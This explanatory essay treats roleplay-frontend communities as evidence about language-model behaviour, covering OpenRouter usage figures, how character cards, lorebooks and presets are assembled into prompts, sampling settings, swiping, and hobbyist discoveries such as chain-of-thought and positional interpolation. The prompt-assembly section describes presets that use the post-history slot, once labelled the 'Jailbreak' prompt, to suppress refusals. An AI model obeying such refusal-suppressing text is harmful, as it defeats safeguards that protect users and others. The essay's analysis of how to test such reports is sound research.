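# Roleplay frontend communities as a source of evidence about how AI models behave

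## What roleplay frontends are and how much they are used

A roleplay frontend is a chat program that lets a user talk to a written character. The user chooses the character and a language model. The program combines the character's description with the conversation so far, sends the result to the model and displays the reply. SillyTavern, a free program maintained by volunteers, is a well-known example. Hobbyists have built websites for sharing characters and forums for trading advice, and companies run similar hosted services.

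People in these communities give models personas that developers rarely think to test, and keep them in those personas for conversations much longer than most tests. How the software divides control and how many people it reaches partly determine whether the communities are a useful source of evidence about AI models or mainly a source of harm.

### Models, prompts and personas

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes what is likely to come next. It writes a reply by doing this repeatedly. It works in tokens, which are short words or fragments of words. A thousand tokens make roughly 750 words of English, and providers measure and bill usage in tokens. The prompt is everything the model receives before it writes a reply. In a chat, this includes the user's latest message, the earlier conversation and any instructions from the user or the operator of the service.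 The context window is the limit on how many tokens the model can take in at once. An ordinary chat model has no memory of the conversation beyond the prompt, so it can't use anything the program leaves out.

Developers build a model in two stages. They first train it on a very large amount of text, which teaches it to continue almost any kind of document, including novels, film scripts and forum arguments. In the second stage, post-training, they train it on examples of good answers and on ratings of its own answers, until it behaves by default as a helpful and polite assistant. A persona is the character a model is speaking as at a given moment, and this assistant character is the default assistant persona. (In SillyTavern's menus, "persona" instead means the user's description of themselves.) Post-training also teaches the model to decline some requests, and these answers are called refusals.

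A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. Asking a model to play a pirate is ordinary roleplay, but it becomes a jailbreak if the purpose is to get instructions that the model would otherwise withhold. Red teaming is a deliberate search for a system's failures in order to fix them. Elicitation is a broader term for drawing out any behaviour that a model can produce but does not usually show. For example, a hobbyist who finds wording that makes a cheerful model write a convincingly sullen teenager is doing elicitation, though they would probably call it fixing the card.

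### Who controls what

With a roleplay frontend, the user controls nearly everything. SillyTavern runs on the user's computer and contains no model, so the user has to connect it to one, either on the same machine or at a cloud service. The program runs on almost any computer, but its documentation recommends an NVIDIA graphics card with at least 6 GB of memory for people who also want to run the model locally. Each conversation starts from a character card, which the documentation defines as "a collection of prompts that set the behavior of the LLM" (large language model). The card can describe a fictional character, a famous person, an assistant for some task or an abstract scenario, and users can rewrite any of it. They can also add lorebooks, which are background notes that enter the prompt when their keywords come up, and presets, which are shared bundles of instructions and generation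 settings that apply to every character.

Most people download their cards from a repository such as Chub AI, which also offers its own chat service, rather than writing them from scratch. The repository's operator decides which cards to list and how to label them. After a card is downloaded, the operator cannot control which model runs it or see what the model writes.

A character platform gives the operator far more control. On Character.AI, users write the characters, but the company has supplied the model, filtered messages in both directions and set the age limit. JanitorAI is harder to classify because its users talk on its website to characters that other users made, as on Character.AI, but can also connect an outside model of their choice. OpenRouter's *Best Roleplay (RP) & Creative Writing AI Models by Usage* gives JanitorAI and SillyTavern users the same instructions: create a key,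 paste it into the frontend and pick a model.

All of these depend on a model provider. If the model is proprietary, meaning that its developer keeps the trained parameters (the weights) to itself, every prompt passes through servers run by the developer or a licensed partner, either of which can filter requests or close an account. Anyone can download, alter and host an open-weight model, and its developer has no practical control over it after release. Many hobbyists reach both kinds through a router, a company that forwards requests to many providers under one account. OpenRouter matters most here because it publishes data.

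This division of labour makes it hard for researchers to study cards and conversations together. Repositories hold the cards but not the conversations. Model providers can receive the assembled prompts but can't easily tell which card or preset they came from. Character platforms hold both cards and conversations, but have commercial and legal reasons to keep them private.

### From AI Dungeon to SillyTavern

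Nick Walton, who worked in a deep learning laboratory at Brigham Young University, built the first version of AI Dungeon at a hackathon in March 2019. He had recently played Dungeons & Dragons for the first time and wondered whether a language model could act as the dungeon master. That version ran on OpenAI's GPT-2 and gave players a list of actions to choose from. In December 2019 he released a new version in which players could type anything. More than 100,000 people played it within a week, and the game had reached 1.5 million players by June 2020. Character.AI, which two designers of Google's LaMDA chatbot founded in 2021, focused on characters rather than stories. It opened to the public in September 2022, about eleven weeks before ChatGPT. Anyone could create a character by writing a description and a greeting, then publish it for others to talk to. By January 2024 the site had 3.5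 million visitors a day, most of them aged 16 to 30.

SillyTavern began in February 2023 as a fork of TavernAI, a copy of its code that new developers took in their own direction. More than 300 people have since contributed to it. Unlike Character.AI, it let hobbyists keep a character while changing the underlying model, so they could compare how two models played the same part. Character.AI barred under-18s from its chatbots in November 2025 and filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, citing high costs and potential liabilities from litigation. Disney agreed to buy some of its assets.

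### What the OpenRouter study found

The best public measurement of roleplay is *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study by staff of OpenRouter and the venture capital firm a16z. They analysed records of more than 100 trillion tokens that passed through OpenRouter. The records included the model, the time, the token counts and, for a sample, a subject label, but not the text of any conversation.

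Roleplay accounted for about 52% of the tokens that open-weight models processed, followed by programming at 15 to 20%. Open-weight models handled around a third of OpenRouter's tokens in late 2025, so open-weight roleplay made up roughly a sixth of the router's traffic, and proprietary models carried some more. The 52% is therefore not a share of all AI use, though people sometimes repeat it as one. Aubakirova and colleagues describe the total volume of roleplay as nearly rivalling programming. They base this on a logarithmic chart, where a small gap can represent a large multiple, and elsewhere they put programming above half of all tokens by the end of the period.

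Nearly 60% of roleplay tokens were labeled as roleplaying games, 15.6% as writers' resources and 15.4% as adult content. The paper takes this as a sign that users treat models as "character engines" more than as casual chat partners. That seems a fair reading of the labels, but they are crude, for reasons given below.

The mix of models changed quickly over 2025. In May, proprietary models served about 70% of roleplay tokens, open-weight models from outside China 22%, and Chinese open-weight models 8%. By late in the year, the proprietary share had fallen to 42% and the non-Chinese open-weight share had risen to 43%, which leaves about 15% for Chinese models. That remainder conflicts with a caption in the same study, according to which Chinese and other open-weight models split the traffic about evenly, so the Chinese figure is less reliable than the fall in the proprietary share.

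The study suggests that roleplay users choose open-weight models because they are easier to customise and have fewer content filters. Cost probably matters too, since roleplay was among the high-volume uses for which people paid no more than about the median price of $0.73 per million tokens. But nobody asked the users, and request records cannot show whether they wanted fewer refusals or lower prices.

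Usage also varied a lot by provider. Roleplay and casual chat often made up more than two thirds of the tokens on DeepSeek's models, while programming and technology made up over 80% of those on Anthropic's Claude. Roleplay communities will therefore have more experience with some developers' models in character than with others. The developers whose models they know best in this way are not necessarily those that publish the most safety research.

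### How far the figures can be trusted

OpenRouter labelled only about 0.25% of prompts and responses, drawn from users who had agreed to share data in return for a discount. With billions of requests, that is still a very large sample, but relying on users who consented might bias it. Roleplayers watch their spending, so the discount could make them more likely to agree, though many write things they would rather keep private. It is hard to say which effect is larger.

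The labelling method worries me-too comparisons more than the headline.

The labels are less reliable for comparing kinds of roleplay than for the overall total. An automatic classifier from Google read at most the first 1,000 characters of each prompt, a couple of hundred words. In a roleplay prompt, those words usually come from the preset or the card, so the label reflects how the user set up the scene rather than what happened in it. A story that turns sexual at the fortieth message may not be counted as adult, so the 15.4% adult figure could easily be too low. The classifier might also count a business prompt as roleplay if it opens by telling the model to act as a tax adviser.

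The roleplay category is also broad, and its definition differs between the paper and the web edition. In the paper, it includes roleplaying games, "creative dialogue" and all content labeled adult. In the web edition, Aubakirova and colleagues list adult content as a separate category. Excluding adult content would lower the 52% to about 44%, if it makes up the same share of open-weight roleplay as of roleplay overall.

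Chris Clark, OpenRouter's chief operating officer, has estimated that the router carries about 1% of the world's inference (the running of trained models), according to 凤凰网's *AI开始替人类调用AI！token用量已是人类5.2倍* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site. Its customers are comfortable with API keys and model menus. On ChatGPT, by contrast, OpenAI's 2025 analysis found that writing fiction made up 1.4% of use. OpenRouter's data also exclude platforms that run their own models and models that people run at home. Aubakirova and colleagues acknowledge that the lack of data on home use hides a meaningful part of the use of small models. These gaps suggest that the study overstates roleplay's share of all AI use but misses much of its total volume.

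Finally, token counts are a poor measure of the number of users. A frontend resends much of the conversation with every message, so one person in a long story can use more tokens than many people who each ask a single question.

### What 2026 adds

The study's successor, OpenRouter's *State of AI, 2026* (2026), covers 3.13 quadrillion tokens from December 2025 to November 2026, 25 times the total for the year before. It has no chapter on usage by subject. Its main finding is the growth of agents, programs in which a model calls tools and works through many steps with little supervision. Accounts that behave like agents sent 79% of tokens in November 2026, up from 19% in December 2025. Open-weight models' share of tokens rose from 31% at the start of that period to 78% in the week of 23 November.

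Given these two figures, the 52% no longer describes current use. If agents send 79% of tokens, everything else accounts for 21%. Even if all of that were roleplay on open-weight models, it would make up only about 27% of open-weight tokens. This limit is rough because OpenRouter classifies accounts by their behavior, and it might count a platform that sends thousands of users' chats through one account as an agent.

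A smaller share does not necessarily mean less roleplay. The router processed 250 trillion tokens in the last full week of November 2026, and agents used 8.3 times as many as humans did. That implies roughly 24 trillion tokens from accounts classed as human, more than four times what the entire router handled in the first week of December 2025. It is unknown how many of those accounts' tokens were roleplay.

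Few public usage figures exist for individual services. OpenRouter's *Roleplay Rankings* lists JanitorAI at 31.2 billion tokens, SillyTavern at 8.53 billion and Chub AI at 4.1 billion. The list gives no date or time window, so it is useful mainly for comparing services. JanitorAI accounts for about half of the total across the 18 services listed. The comparison is incomplete because it omits SillyTavern users who run a model at home or pay a provider directly. OpenRouter cautions that its general rankings do not measure users or spending and exclude requests that a user or app keeps private.

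OpenRouter orders its list of top roleplay models by each model's total traffic, including all coding and agent work, so a high rank is weak evidence of what roleplayers prefer. In early December 2026, versions of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Tencent's Hy4 led the list.

### Why so little of this is on record

Usage data can show that a great many people run models in character, but not how the models behave in those roles. The announcement of the 2025 study, a16z's *State of AI*, left even the basic question to future researchers: "Why is roleplay so dominant across models?"

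The people with the most detailed answers mostly post on Reddit, talk in Discord servers and put guides on paste sites, where anyone can publish a page of text without an account, rather than writing papers. SillyTavern's own contact options for reaching its developers are Discord, Reddit and GitHub. Search engines do not index most Discord conversations. A guide on a paste site may have no named author, and its owner can rewrite or delete it without notice. Someone who reports that a model turns every villain kind after thirty messages may not record the model version, the preset or the number of attempts. By the time a researcher wants to check the report, the provider may have replaced the model.

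Academics have studied character platforms more readily than frontends, and one safety study covered 16 platforms. A researcher can open an account on a platform and send every character the same questions. Frontends have no standard setup to test, because each user's combination of model, card, lorebook and preset may exist on only one computer.

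## How a character card becomes the text a model reads

A frontend builds a new prompt for every reply. It arranges text from the card, the preset, the lorebook and the conversation, leaving out whatever doesn't fit in the context window. The model receives this as one long document, though the user sees a chat window. In a long conversation, the model's own earlier replies make up most of the document.

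The example character in this section is Agnes Tulloch, who keeps a lighthouse on a rock off the west coast of Scotland in 1911. She is gruff, proud of her lamp and wary of visitors. The user plays Tom, a deckhand from the supply boat, stranded there for the night by a storm.

### The card and its file

A character card is usually a PNG image of the character. PNG files can hold blocks of text that image viewers ignore, and one of these blocks contains the card's text as JSON, a common format for labelled fields. According to *Character Cards as Community Evolved Persona Specification*, an overview of the format, this favours easy sharing over readability. Someone can post Agnes on a forum as a portrait, and anyone who saves the original file and loads it into a frontend gets the whole character, but the card's text isn't visible in the portrait itself.

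Chatbot Manager's *V2 AI Character Cards, Additions to V1* (2025) lists six fields in the first version of the format: name, description, personality, scenario, opening message and sample dialogue. Agnes's description covers her history and the layout of the tower, her personality field has a few adjectives, and her scenario field describes the storm. The second version added a system prompt (general instructions for the model), further instructions placed at the end of the prompt, alternative opening messages and a lorebook included in the card. Authors can now instruct the model as well as describe the character, and everyone who downloads the card gets those instructions.

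One of the new fields, the creator's notes, is meant for human readers and normally stays out of the prompt. Card writers use it to advertise their cards. The hobbyist guide *Advanced card writing tricks* recommends summarising each alternative opening there, on the theory that a card has to prompt the human as well as the AI.

Version three has its own block in the image. Programs that write cards often include the older block too, so that older frontends can still open the file. *Format Compatibility*, by motioneffector, gives this reason for one such program. SillyTavern's *character card parser* reads the newer block if there is one and the older block otherwise. An image can hold two copies of a character, so researchers who collect cards need to check that they are reading the copy the frontend would use.

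### Assembling the prompt

The preset usually comes first. SillyTavern's *Prompts* gives the default main instruction in full. It is a one-sentence request for the character's next reply in a fictional chat with the user. Hobbyists' presets tend to be longer. The one in this example is 600 tokens long and specifies past tense, a few paragraphs per reply and no decisions made for Tom. A habit that seems to belong to Agnes may come from the preset rather than her card.

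The user's persona (one line about Tom) and the card's description, personality and scenario come next. The program replaces placeholders with the two names as it adds them. SillyTavern's *Character Design* classes the card's name, description, personality and scenario as permanent, because they go into every request. Agnes's card is modest at 900 tokens, counting her opening message and the line about Tom. JanitorAI's *The Basics* recommends staying under 2,500 permanent tokens.

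The lorebook text that the model receives changes during the chat because the program searches only the most recent messages for keywords. Suppose Agnes's lorebook has an entry for the *Dunlin*, a coal steamer that struck the reef in 1887 with her brother Rab aboard. A second entry, with "Rab" as its keyword, explains that the two had quarrelled that morning. If Tom asks about the *Dunlin*, the program adds the first entry. It can then search that entry's text, find Rab's name and add the second entry. SillyTavern's *World Info* calls this recursive scanning. The model then receives the information about the quarrel even though Tom never mentioned a brother.

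The search covers the model's replies as well as the user's messages. If Agnes mentions the *Dunlin* unasked, her reply adds the entry about the wreck to the model's next prompt. Authors can also give an entry a probability, or a timer that keeps it active for several messages. One example from SillyTavern is a 1% chance of waking an Elder God each time someone mentions its name. The same conversation can therefore produce different prompts, apart from any randomness in how the model replies. A budget limits how much lore can enter the prompt at once. The *World Info Encyclopedia*, a guide by the hobbyists kingbri, Alicat and Trappu, puts the default limit at 25% of the context. Agnes's active entries total 400 tokens.

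The next 500 tokens are sample dialogue in which Agnes answers questions about the weather and the tea. This shows the model how she talks, which usually works better than describing her speech with adjectives. The opening message follows. According to SillyCard, a guide to the format, the specification requires the character to speak first, using exactly this text. The card's author wrote the message, but the model receives it as if it were its own first reply. In *Character Design*, the developers therefore advise making it long, since a short greeting tends to lead to short replies.

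The conversation so far follows the opening message. *Prompts* calls this history the model's "style guide for word choice and writing style" and warns that changing the main instruction partway through a chat has little effect. One would expect this from a program that continues text. By the thirtieth exchange, the prompt contains one instruction about how Agnes should sound and thirty examples of how she has sounded, and the model tends to follow the examples.

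Users who want to change the direction of a roleplay put their text near the end, where it has more influence. One way is an author's note, a short passage that the program inserts a chosen number of messages from the bottom. The user might write that Agnes has caught a cold. SillyTavern's *Author's Note* says that, as a rule of thumb, a note closer to the bottom affects the next reply more. AI Dungeon also has author's notes, and its *What is Author’s Note?* describes them as a way to compensate for a model that could take in only about 1,000 words at a time.

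Post-history instructions come even later, after the user's newest message. According to SillyTavern, models usually give them priority over the main instruction. Most of these instructions could be mundane, such as a reminder to keep replies short. Some presets and cards use the slot for text meant to discourage the model from refusing, and a few of the placeholders in *Character Design* still call it the "Jailbreak" prompt. A card can replace the user's post-history instructions with its author's if the user has allowed that. The contents of this slot are among the first things to check when interpreting a report of alarming behaviour. If a model drops its usual caution while playing Agnes, that is much less surprising when the prompt ended with an instruction to do so than when it only described a lighthouse.

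### What happens when the prompt is too long

When the conversation outgrows the context window, SillyTavern drops the sample dialogue first, then the oldest messages. A dotted line in the chat marks the cutoff, as SillyTavern's *Common Settings* explains. The card's permanent fields stay, so the model still reads Agnes's character description after the messages about the evening have been dropped.

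How soon this happens depends on the service. Storychat, a hosted character platform, gives its limit as roughly 8,000 to 9,000 tokens. With Agnes's preset, card and lorebook, 8,000 tokens would leave room for about the last fourteen exchanges. Many current models could hold hundreds of exchanges, though users may set a lower limit to save money.

The usual remedy is for the program to ask a model to summarize the story, then add the summary to later prompts. SillyTavern's *Summarize* advises users to check these summaries by hand because they can omit important details or include invented ones. If a summary includes an invented promise by Tom to stay until spring, later replies may treat that promise as part of the story. An outsider who reads the chat without the summary might mistake this for spontaneous confusion.

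### The lighthouse keeper after thirty exchanges

Suppose Tom's messages average 120 tokens, Agnes's replies average 300, and nothing has dropped out yet. After thirty exchanges, the text is made up as follows.

| Part of the prompt | Tokens | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Preset | 600 | 4% |
| Card | 900 | 6% |
| Active lorebook entries | 400 | 3% |
| Sample dialogue | 500 | 3% |
| Thirty user messages | 3,600 | 24% |
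| Thirty model replies | 9,000 | 60% |
| Total | 15,000 | 100% |

The total is around 11,000 words. The card makes up 6% of it, and the model's own in-character writing makes up 60%. The model's share was about 45% after ten exchanges, and with these message lengths it would approach 71% if the chat continued indefinitely with an unlimited context window.

This gives the model's early replies a lot of influence. If Agnes softens a little in her third reply, every later prompt includes that softer reply, even though the card hasn't changed and the user may not have noticed. The loop can also keep her steady, since thirty consistent replies are strong evidence about what the thirty-first should sound like. We can't predict from the arithmetic which of these will happen with a given model, only that the model's past output becomes its main example.

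Because the frontend resends the history each time, the thirty requests add up to about 258,000 tokens of input for 9,000 tokens of Agnes.

### Chat completion and text completion

A frontend can send the assembled text as a list of messages, each marked as coming from the system, the user or the assistant (chat completion), or as one continuous string that the model continues (text completion). Large providers have moved towards lists. OpenAI last updated its text completion interface in July 2023, and Anthropic describes a similar change from a raw prompt to messages with roles. Many programs for running models locally still offer both, and SillyTavern's *API Connections* cautions against assuming that text completion means a local model.

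The choice affects whose words the model appears to be continuing. In chat completion, Agnes's lines carry the assistant label, so the model is playing a gruff lighthouse keeper in the place where it normally speaks as the default assistant persona. In text completion, the frontend can end the string with Agnes's name and a colon, as SillyTavern's *Context Template* shows, and the most natural continuation is whatever she says next. No assistant has to appear anywhere. (The model may then carry on and write Tom's answer too, so frontends commonly stop it when his name comes up.)

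In practice, text completion and chat completion overlap. Most models used for text completion come with a template that puts user and assistant markers back into the string. Chat completion can also lose its role labels. Some providers reject certain sequences of roles, so SillyTavern's *Chat Completions* describes several ways to rearrange messages before sending them, the most drastic of which merges everything into a single user message. With that setting, all of Agnes's earlier replies reach the model as text from the user.

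A preset can shift the labels in the other direction. SillyTavern's Prompt Manager lets users assign any inserted passage to the system, the user or the assistant, so a prompt may contain "assistant" text that no model wrote. A transcript of the visible chat doesn't show any of this, so researchers who want to know what a model was responding to need the assembled prompt, which SillyTavern can display for each reply.

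### What the sampling settings change

At each step, the model scores every possible next token. The software converts the scores into probabilities and uses them to pick one token at random. Sampling settings change the probabilities before the token is picked.

Temperature is the best known of these settings. The software divides each token's score by the temperature, *T*, before converting it to a probability, so a token with score *z* gets a probability proportional to exp(*z*/*T*). A lower temperature widens the gap in probability between likely and unlikely tokens, and a higher one narrows it. Sphiratrioth's *Silly Tavern Presets* offers versions of one preset at temperatures of 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3. Suppose Tom has told a joke, and at 1.0 the model gives Agnes a 60% chance of grunting, a 30% chance of nodding and a 10% chance of laughing. Her chance of laughing falls to about 5% at 0.7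 and rises to about 14% at 1.3. A reply of 300 tokens involves 300 such random choices, each depending on the ones before, so a small change in temperature can noticeably change how Agnes behaves.

Other settings remove unlikely tokens. Top K keeps a fixed number of the most likely tokens. Top P keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to a chosen total, so a Top P of 0.9 would leave Agnes grunting or nodding. Min-P removes tokens whose probability is below a chosen fraction of the most likely token's. NovelAI's *Slider Settings* gives the example of a leading token at 0.6 and a Min-P of 0.1, which removes everything below 0.06. At that setting, Agnes could still laugh. A repetition penalty makes recently used tokens less likely. This helps when a character gets stuck on a phrase, but too high a penalty garbles the text.

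People who never change these settings still use defaults that someone else chose. The *LLM Sampling Parameters Guide* (2025) compares the defaults of llama.cpp and Ollama, two popular programs for running models at home. Both use a temperature of 0.8, but llama.cpp sets Min-P to 0.1 and applies no repetition penalty, while Ollama turns Min-P off and applies a penalty of 1.1. Two hobbyists could therefore give the same model the same prompt and accurately report different behavior.

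### Regenerating, editing and branching

Users don't have to keep the first reply the model gives. SillyTavern's *Chatting* describes a "swipe" button that produces another version of the latest reply. Luker's *Chat Management*, written for a similar frontend, explains that swiping, unlike regenerating, keeps the earlier versions so the user can choose among them. Only the chosen version goes into the next prompt.

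Users have good reason to be picky. In *Prompts*, the developers urge them never to let the AI "get away" with something they dislike, but to fix the prompt and try again before continuing. They add that this helps the AI learn. Strictly speaking, the model learns nothing, because its weights don't change, but the user is improving the examples it will continue from, and within one conversation that can look much like learning.

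This selection limits what a transcript can show about a model. Suppose one reply in five catches Agnes's gruffness and the rest make her too friendly. A user who swipes until a gruff reply appears will need five attempts on average, though probably fewer later on as good examples accumulate. After thirty turns, the transcript will contain thirty gruff replies. It is sound evidence that the model can write Agnes, but it gives almost no idea how often the model would do so if the user always took the first reply.

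Selection also makes rare behaviour easier to find. If something happens in 1% of replies, independently each time, a person who accepts thirty first drafts has a 26% chance of seeing it, while a person who reads five versions of each has a 78% chance. In a large community, some very unusual replies will turn up, but the people who post them rarely mention the many ordinary ones they discarded. Chats that include the rejected swipes would be much more useful to researchers than chats without them, because the rejects show what else the model wrote from the same prompt.

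A user can also edit the chat. If they change Agnes's "Welcome, dear" to "Wipe your boots", the next prompt will contain the new line under her name with no sign of the change. They can also delete a message, or hide it from the model while leaving it on the screen. With some models, SillyTavern shows the likely alternatives for each token in a reply. The user can click one, and the model rewrites the rest of the reply from that point. This works with several local programs but, according to SillyTavern, does not appear to be available for Anthropic's or Google's models. Changing a single word can change the direction of a reply, and afterwards nobody can tell from the text alone whether the user or the model chose that word.

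Branching applies the same choice to whole conversations. The user copies the chat up to some message and tries a different continuation. In one branch Tom confesses that he broke the lamp, and in the other he blames the wind. The user will probably keep the better story. Branching has since spread beyond roleplay, and Ars Technica's *ChatGPT’s new branching feature is a good reminder* (2025) reported its arrival in ChatGPT that September. Branching is the most promising of these tools for research because two branches are identical up to a known point. A user could run a decent small experiment if they generated several replies in each branch and kept them all.

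In a group chat, one model can play several characters. The program requests one reply at a time and, in chat completion, can add a line at the end of the prompt telling the model whose turn it is. SillyTavern's *Characters* describes a talkativeness slider, from shy to chatty, for each member. If Agnes is joined by an assistant keeper who also replies to every message from Tom, the model's own writing rises to roughly three quarters of the prompt. The user still steers the chat by choosing who speaks and which replies to keep, but the model wrote most of what Agnes responds to. A button can also make the model write Tom's next line, and a user who relied on it would contribute little beyond those choices.

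### Compared with a single-question safety test

In the simplest safety test, a researcher sends a model one harmful question and grades the answer. Developers also run longer, more elaborate tests, but the simple one takes few resources and is easy to repeat. Agnes's chat differs from the simple test in several ways.

The test question might be 50 tokens long, while Agnes's prompt is 15,000. In the test, the model has little to go on besides the question, and it answers as the default assistant persona, with no earlier replies to stay consistent with. In the lighthouse roleplay, Tom would ask Agnes the same question on a stormy night, after the model had already written thirty replies as her.

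The researcher also counts every answer, including the uninteresting ones, and reports a rate, while a roleplay user keeps one answer out of several and shares it as an anecdote. Researchers fix the sampling settings in advance, often at a temperature of zero, which makes the model choose the most likely token each time. Roleplay users adjust the settings until they like the prose.

If a model refuses a question in the test but answers it as Agnes, the persona is only one possible cause. Others are the length of the conversation, the temperature, a line in the preset, or the four refusals that the user swiped past. Someone patient could separate these without much expertise by saving the full prompt, asking the question many times at fixed settings, then removing the history or swapping the card and asking again. Without that work, a screenshot of Agnes misbehaving shows that some combination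 of model, text and repeated attempts produced the reply, which is useful to know but doesn't show whether anyone else is likely to see it.

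## The case for treating these communities as a source of evidence

The strongest argument for paying attention to roleplay communities starts from the fact that a single screenshot can show that a behaviour is possible, though not how common it is. Once someone has found a prompt that brings out an unexpected ability or failure, other people with the same model can usually check it within minutes. Finding the prompt is slower because it takes many attempts by people with different ideas.

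The pseudonymous essayist Gwern argued in *GPT 3*, a page on the model OpenAI announced in 2020, that a failed prompt is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability. The prompt may be poorly worded, or the sampling settings may be wrong. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-3 did no better than chance at judging whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences. The same model later scored above 70% with better prompts.

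A large community is much more likely than a small team to find a prompt that works. Suppose one person in 10,000 would think of a particular idea. A team of 100 testers has about a 1% chance of including such a person, while a community of 100,000 almost certainly includes several. The real advantage is smaller because hobbyists copy each other's presets and cards, so their attempts are far from independent.

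Roleplayers also have a good reason to read closely. Someone who has spent a week on a story will notice when the villain starts talking like a customer service agent, while a tester with four hundred answers to grade may skim. Many roleplayers also try the same character card on several models, and the personas can be very unusual. If the provider changes a model, a user who was talking to the same character the night before can compare the new replies with the old ones.

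These are reasons to expect early discoveries from these communities, but the list of actual ones is fairly short. The best-known concern what models can do rather than how they go wrong.

### AI Dungeon and step-by-step answers

In July 2020, most people could not use GPT-3 directly because OpenAI had limited it to a private test, but they could use it through the game AI Dungeon. The game's subscription mode, Dragon, ran on GPT-3 and cost about $6 a week, according to a reader's email in *GPT-3, etc*, a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution. Players could write their own prompts instead of following the adventure, and the email described some who had got the game to write code, teach pharmacology and translate between English, French and Chinese.

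Other players, on the anonymous forum 4chan, found that a character could solve mathematical problems if they asked it to explain its steps. Gwern's *‘inner monologue (AI)’ directory* lists some of the surviving examples. In one thread, players discovered this while talking to Holo, a wise wolf from a Japanese novel series. A screenshot from another thread shows arithmetic in a scenario with Lilly, a character from a visual novel. On 17 July, a Twitter user called kleptid reported that GPT-3 could also work through candidate answers and check each one.

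The trick works because a model does a limited amount of computation for each token. If it has to answer 17 × 24 with only a number, it must get to 408 almost at once. If it first writes that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, those results become part of the text it continues from, and it only has to add them.

Alex Reisner told the story in The Atlantic in April 2026, in *How 4chan Gamers Accidentally Invented AI Reasoning*. *The Strange Origin of AI's 'Reasoning' Abilities*, Lara Translate's summary of that article, says the players were among the first people in the world to see the technique in action. One of them reasoned that a program built on human language would need to be spoken to like a person. That plausibly explains why roleplayers found the technique early, since asking a wise character to explain herself is natural in a story. The character was probably unnecessary. In *Large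 Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022), Kojima and colleagues raised accuracy on one set of arithmetic word problems from 17.7% to 78.7% by adding a plain instruction to think step by step.

The most careful record from the time is by Zach Robertson, who also used AI Dungeon. Robertson (2020), in *You can probably amplify GPT3directly*, got GPT-3 to propose adding up a list by repeatedly taking the first item and adding it to a running total. He then ran each step in a separate conversation and passed the results between them. He published the conversations and, unlike most people, reported when he had asked for a second reply. He also reported failures, such as the model's trouble adding large numbers.

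A commenter who tried something similar got a much poorer answer. Robertson, who had kept talking to the model and correcting it, suspected that the commenter had given up too soon. Another possible explanation is that the answer came from GPT-2. Nick Walton, AI Dungeon's creator, disclosed that summer that the game used this older model for the first reply to a custom prompt, to stop people from using the game as a back door to GPT-3. Anyone who judged GPT-3 by that first reply was testing the wrong model and could not tell from the screen.

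### Whether chain-of-thought prompting came from there

Researchers call the technique chain-of-thought prompting, a name Wei and colleagues gave it in a January 2022 paper, eighteen months after the 4chan threads. They showed models eight worked examples before each question, and the score of Google's largest model on school-level maths problems rose from 18% to 57%. They found that the method did little for small models. In late 2021, Nye and colleagues had published a related method in which a model writes its working on a "scratchpad".

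The idea predates both the papers and the players. Gwern also lists a 2017 paper by Ling and colleagues, who trained a program to write out its reasoning on algebra problems. Robertson described his own idea as "un-original". The new discovery in July 2020 was that a general-purpose model would write out its reasoning on request, without being trained to.

Some AI safety researchers go further and argue that a small group around AI Dungeon knew the trick for years, and that AI companies improved their models quickly once it became widely known. Others find this implausible because they think anyone who wanted a language model to do maths would try it, and that people inside the labs had discussed it many times. They think it became popular when models became good enough to benefit from it.

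The sceptics are probably right about influence. The threads came before the papers, but the dates don't show that anyone who wrote the papers had read them. But the timing matters more to someone deciding whether to monitor such forums, because a researcher who had read the threads in July 2020 could have started measuring the effect that week.

The episode is less impressive as a precedent for two reasons. First, the players had cheap access to a model that most researchers could not use, an advantage hobbyists rarely have now. Second, we remember these threads because later work proved them right. Players had plenty of other theories about GPT-3, and nobody has counted how many were wrong.

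### A longer context window from a roleplay model

In June 2023, many hobbyists were running Meta's LLaMA models, which could take in only 2,048 tokens. The thirty exchanges with Agnes in the previous section would have needed about seven times that. A hobbyist called kaiokendev found a way to raise the limit to 8,192 tokens while training SuperHOT, a version of LLaMA for roleplay, much of it sexual.

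LLaMA encodes word order by rotating the numbers that represent each token, through angles that increase with the token's position. It was trained on positions up to 2,048. Beyond that, the angles were unlike those in training, and the output soon turned to nonsense. kaiokendev fixed this by multiplying every position by a quarter, so that token 8,192 got the angles that token 2,048 had during training. In general, stretching a model's context from *L* to *L′* tokens means replacing position *m* with *m* × *L*/*L′*. Most tokens then have fractional positions, such as 10.25, but a model can adapt to these with a little extra training.

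About a week later, on 27 June 2023, Chen, Wong and colleagues at Meta published the same method in *Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Positional Interpolation*. They extended LLaMA's context window to 32,768 tokens with at most 1,000 steps of extra training. They also argued mathematically that squeezing positions together disturbs the model much less than running past the range it was trained on. Their paper cites kaiokendev's post as concurrent work.

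The roleplay hobbyist published first, but only by days, and the Meta team must have begun its experiments earlier, so the two appear to have made the discovery independently. It is still the clearest of the precedents, because both versions are dated and the Meta team acknowledged the hobbyist. The need for a longer context also came directly from roleplay, where a short context makes a character forget how the story began.

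Other hobbyists soon improved on the method. A Reddit user called bloc97 posted a version that stretched some of the rotations more than others, and then helped turn it into a paper, *YaRN* (Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues, 2023). DeepSeek later used YaRN to give its V3 model a context of 128,000 tokens. Most of this happened on LocalLLaMA, a forum for people who run models at home for all kinds of purposes, so roleplayers can take credit only for the first step.

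### Sampling and stock phrases

Min-P, the setting that removes tokens much less likely than the most likely one, also came from hobbyists. A developer called Kalomaze introduced it in 2023 in the community around KoboldCpp, a program for running models at home that many roleplayers use. People wanted to raise the temperature to get livelier prose without the occasional absurd word, and Min-P seemed to let them. In the formal paper, *Turning Up the Heat* (July 2024), Nguyen, Baker and colleagues reported better quality and diversity than with older methods. A leading machine learning conference chose the paper for an oral presentation in 2025.

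In *Turning Down the Heat* (2025), Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch then re-examined the evidence. They found that the original analysis of human ratings had left out some data and misapplied its statistical tests. With those problems corrected, the ratings did not show that Min-P was better. Its advantage on benchmarks largely disappeared once every method got the same amount of tuning.

Hobbyists were clearly first with Min-P, but it is much less certain what they discovered. Thousands of people preferred it, but most of them had chosen the setting themselves and knew it was on when they judged the results. A community can be very good at coming up with possible improvements but poor at telling which ones work.

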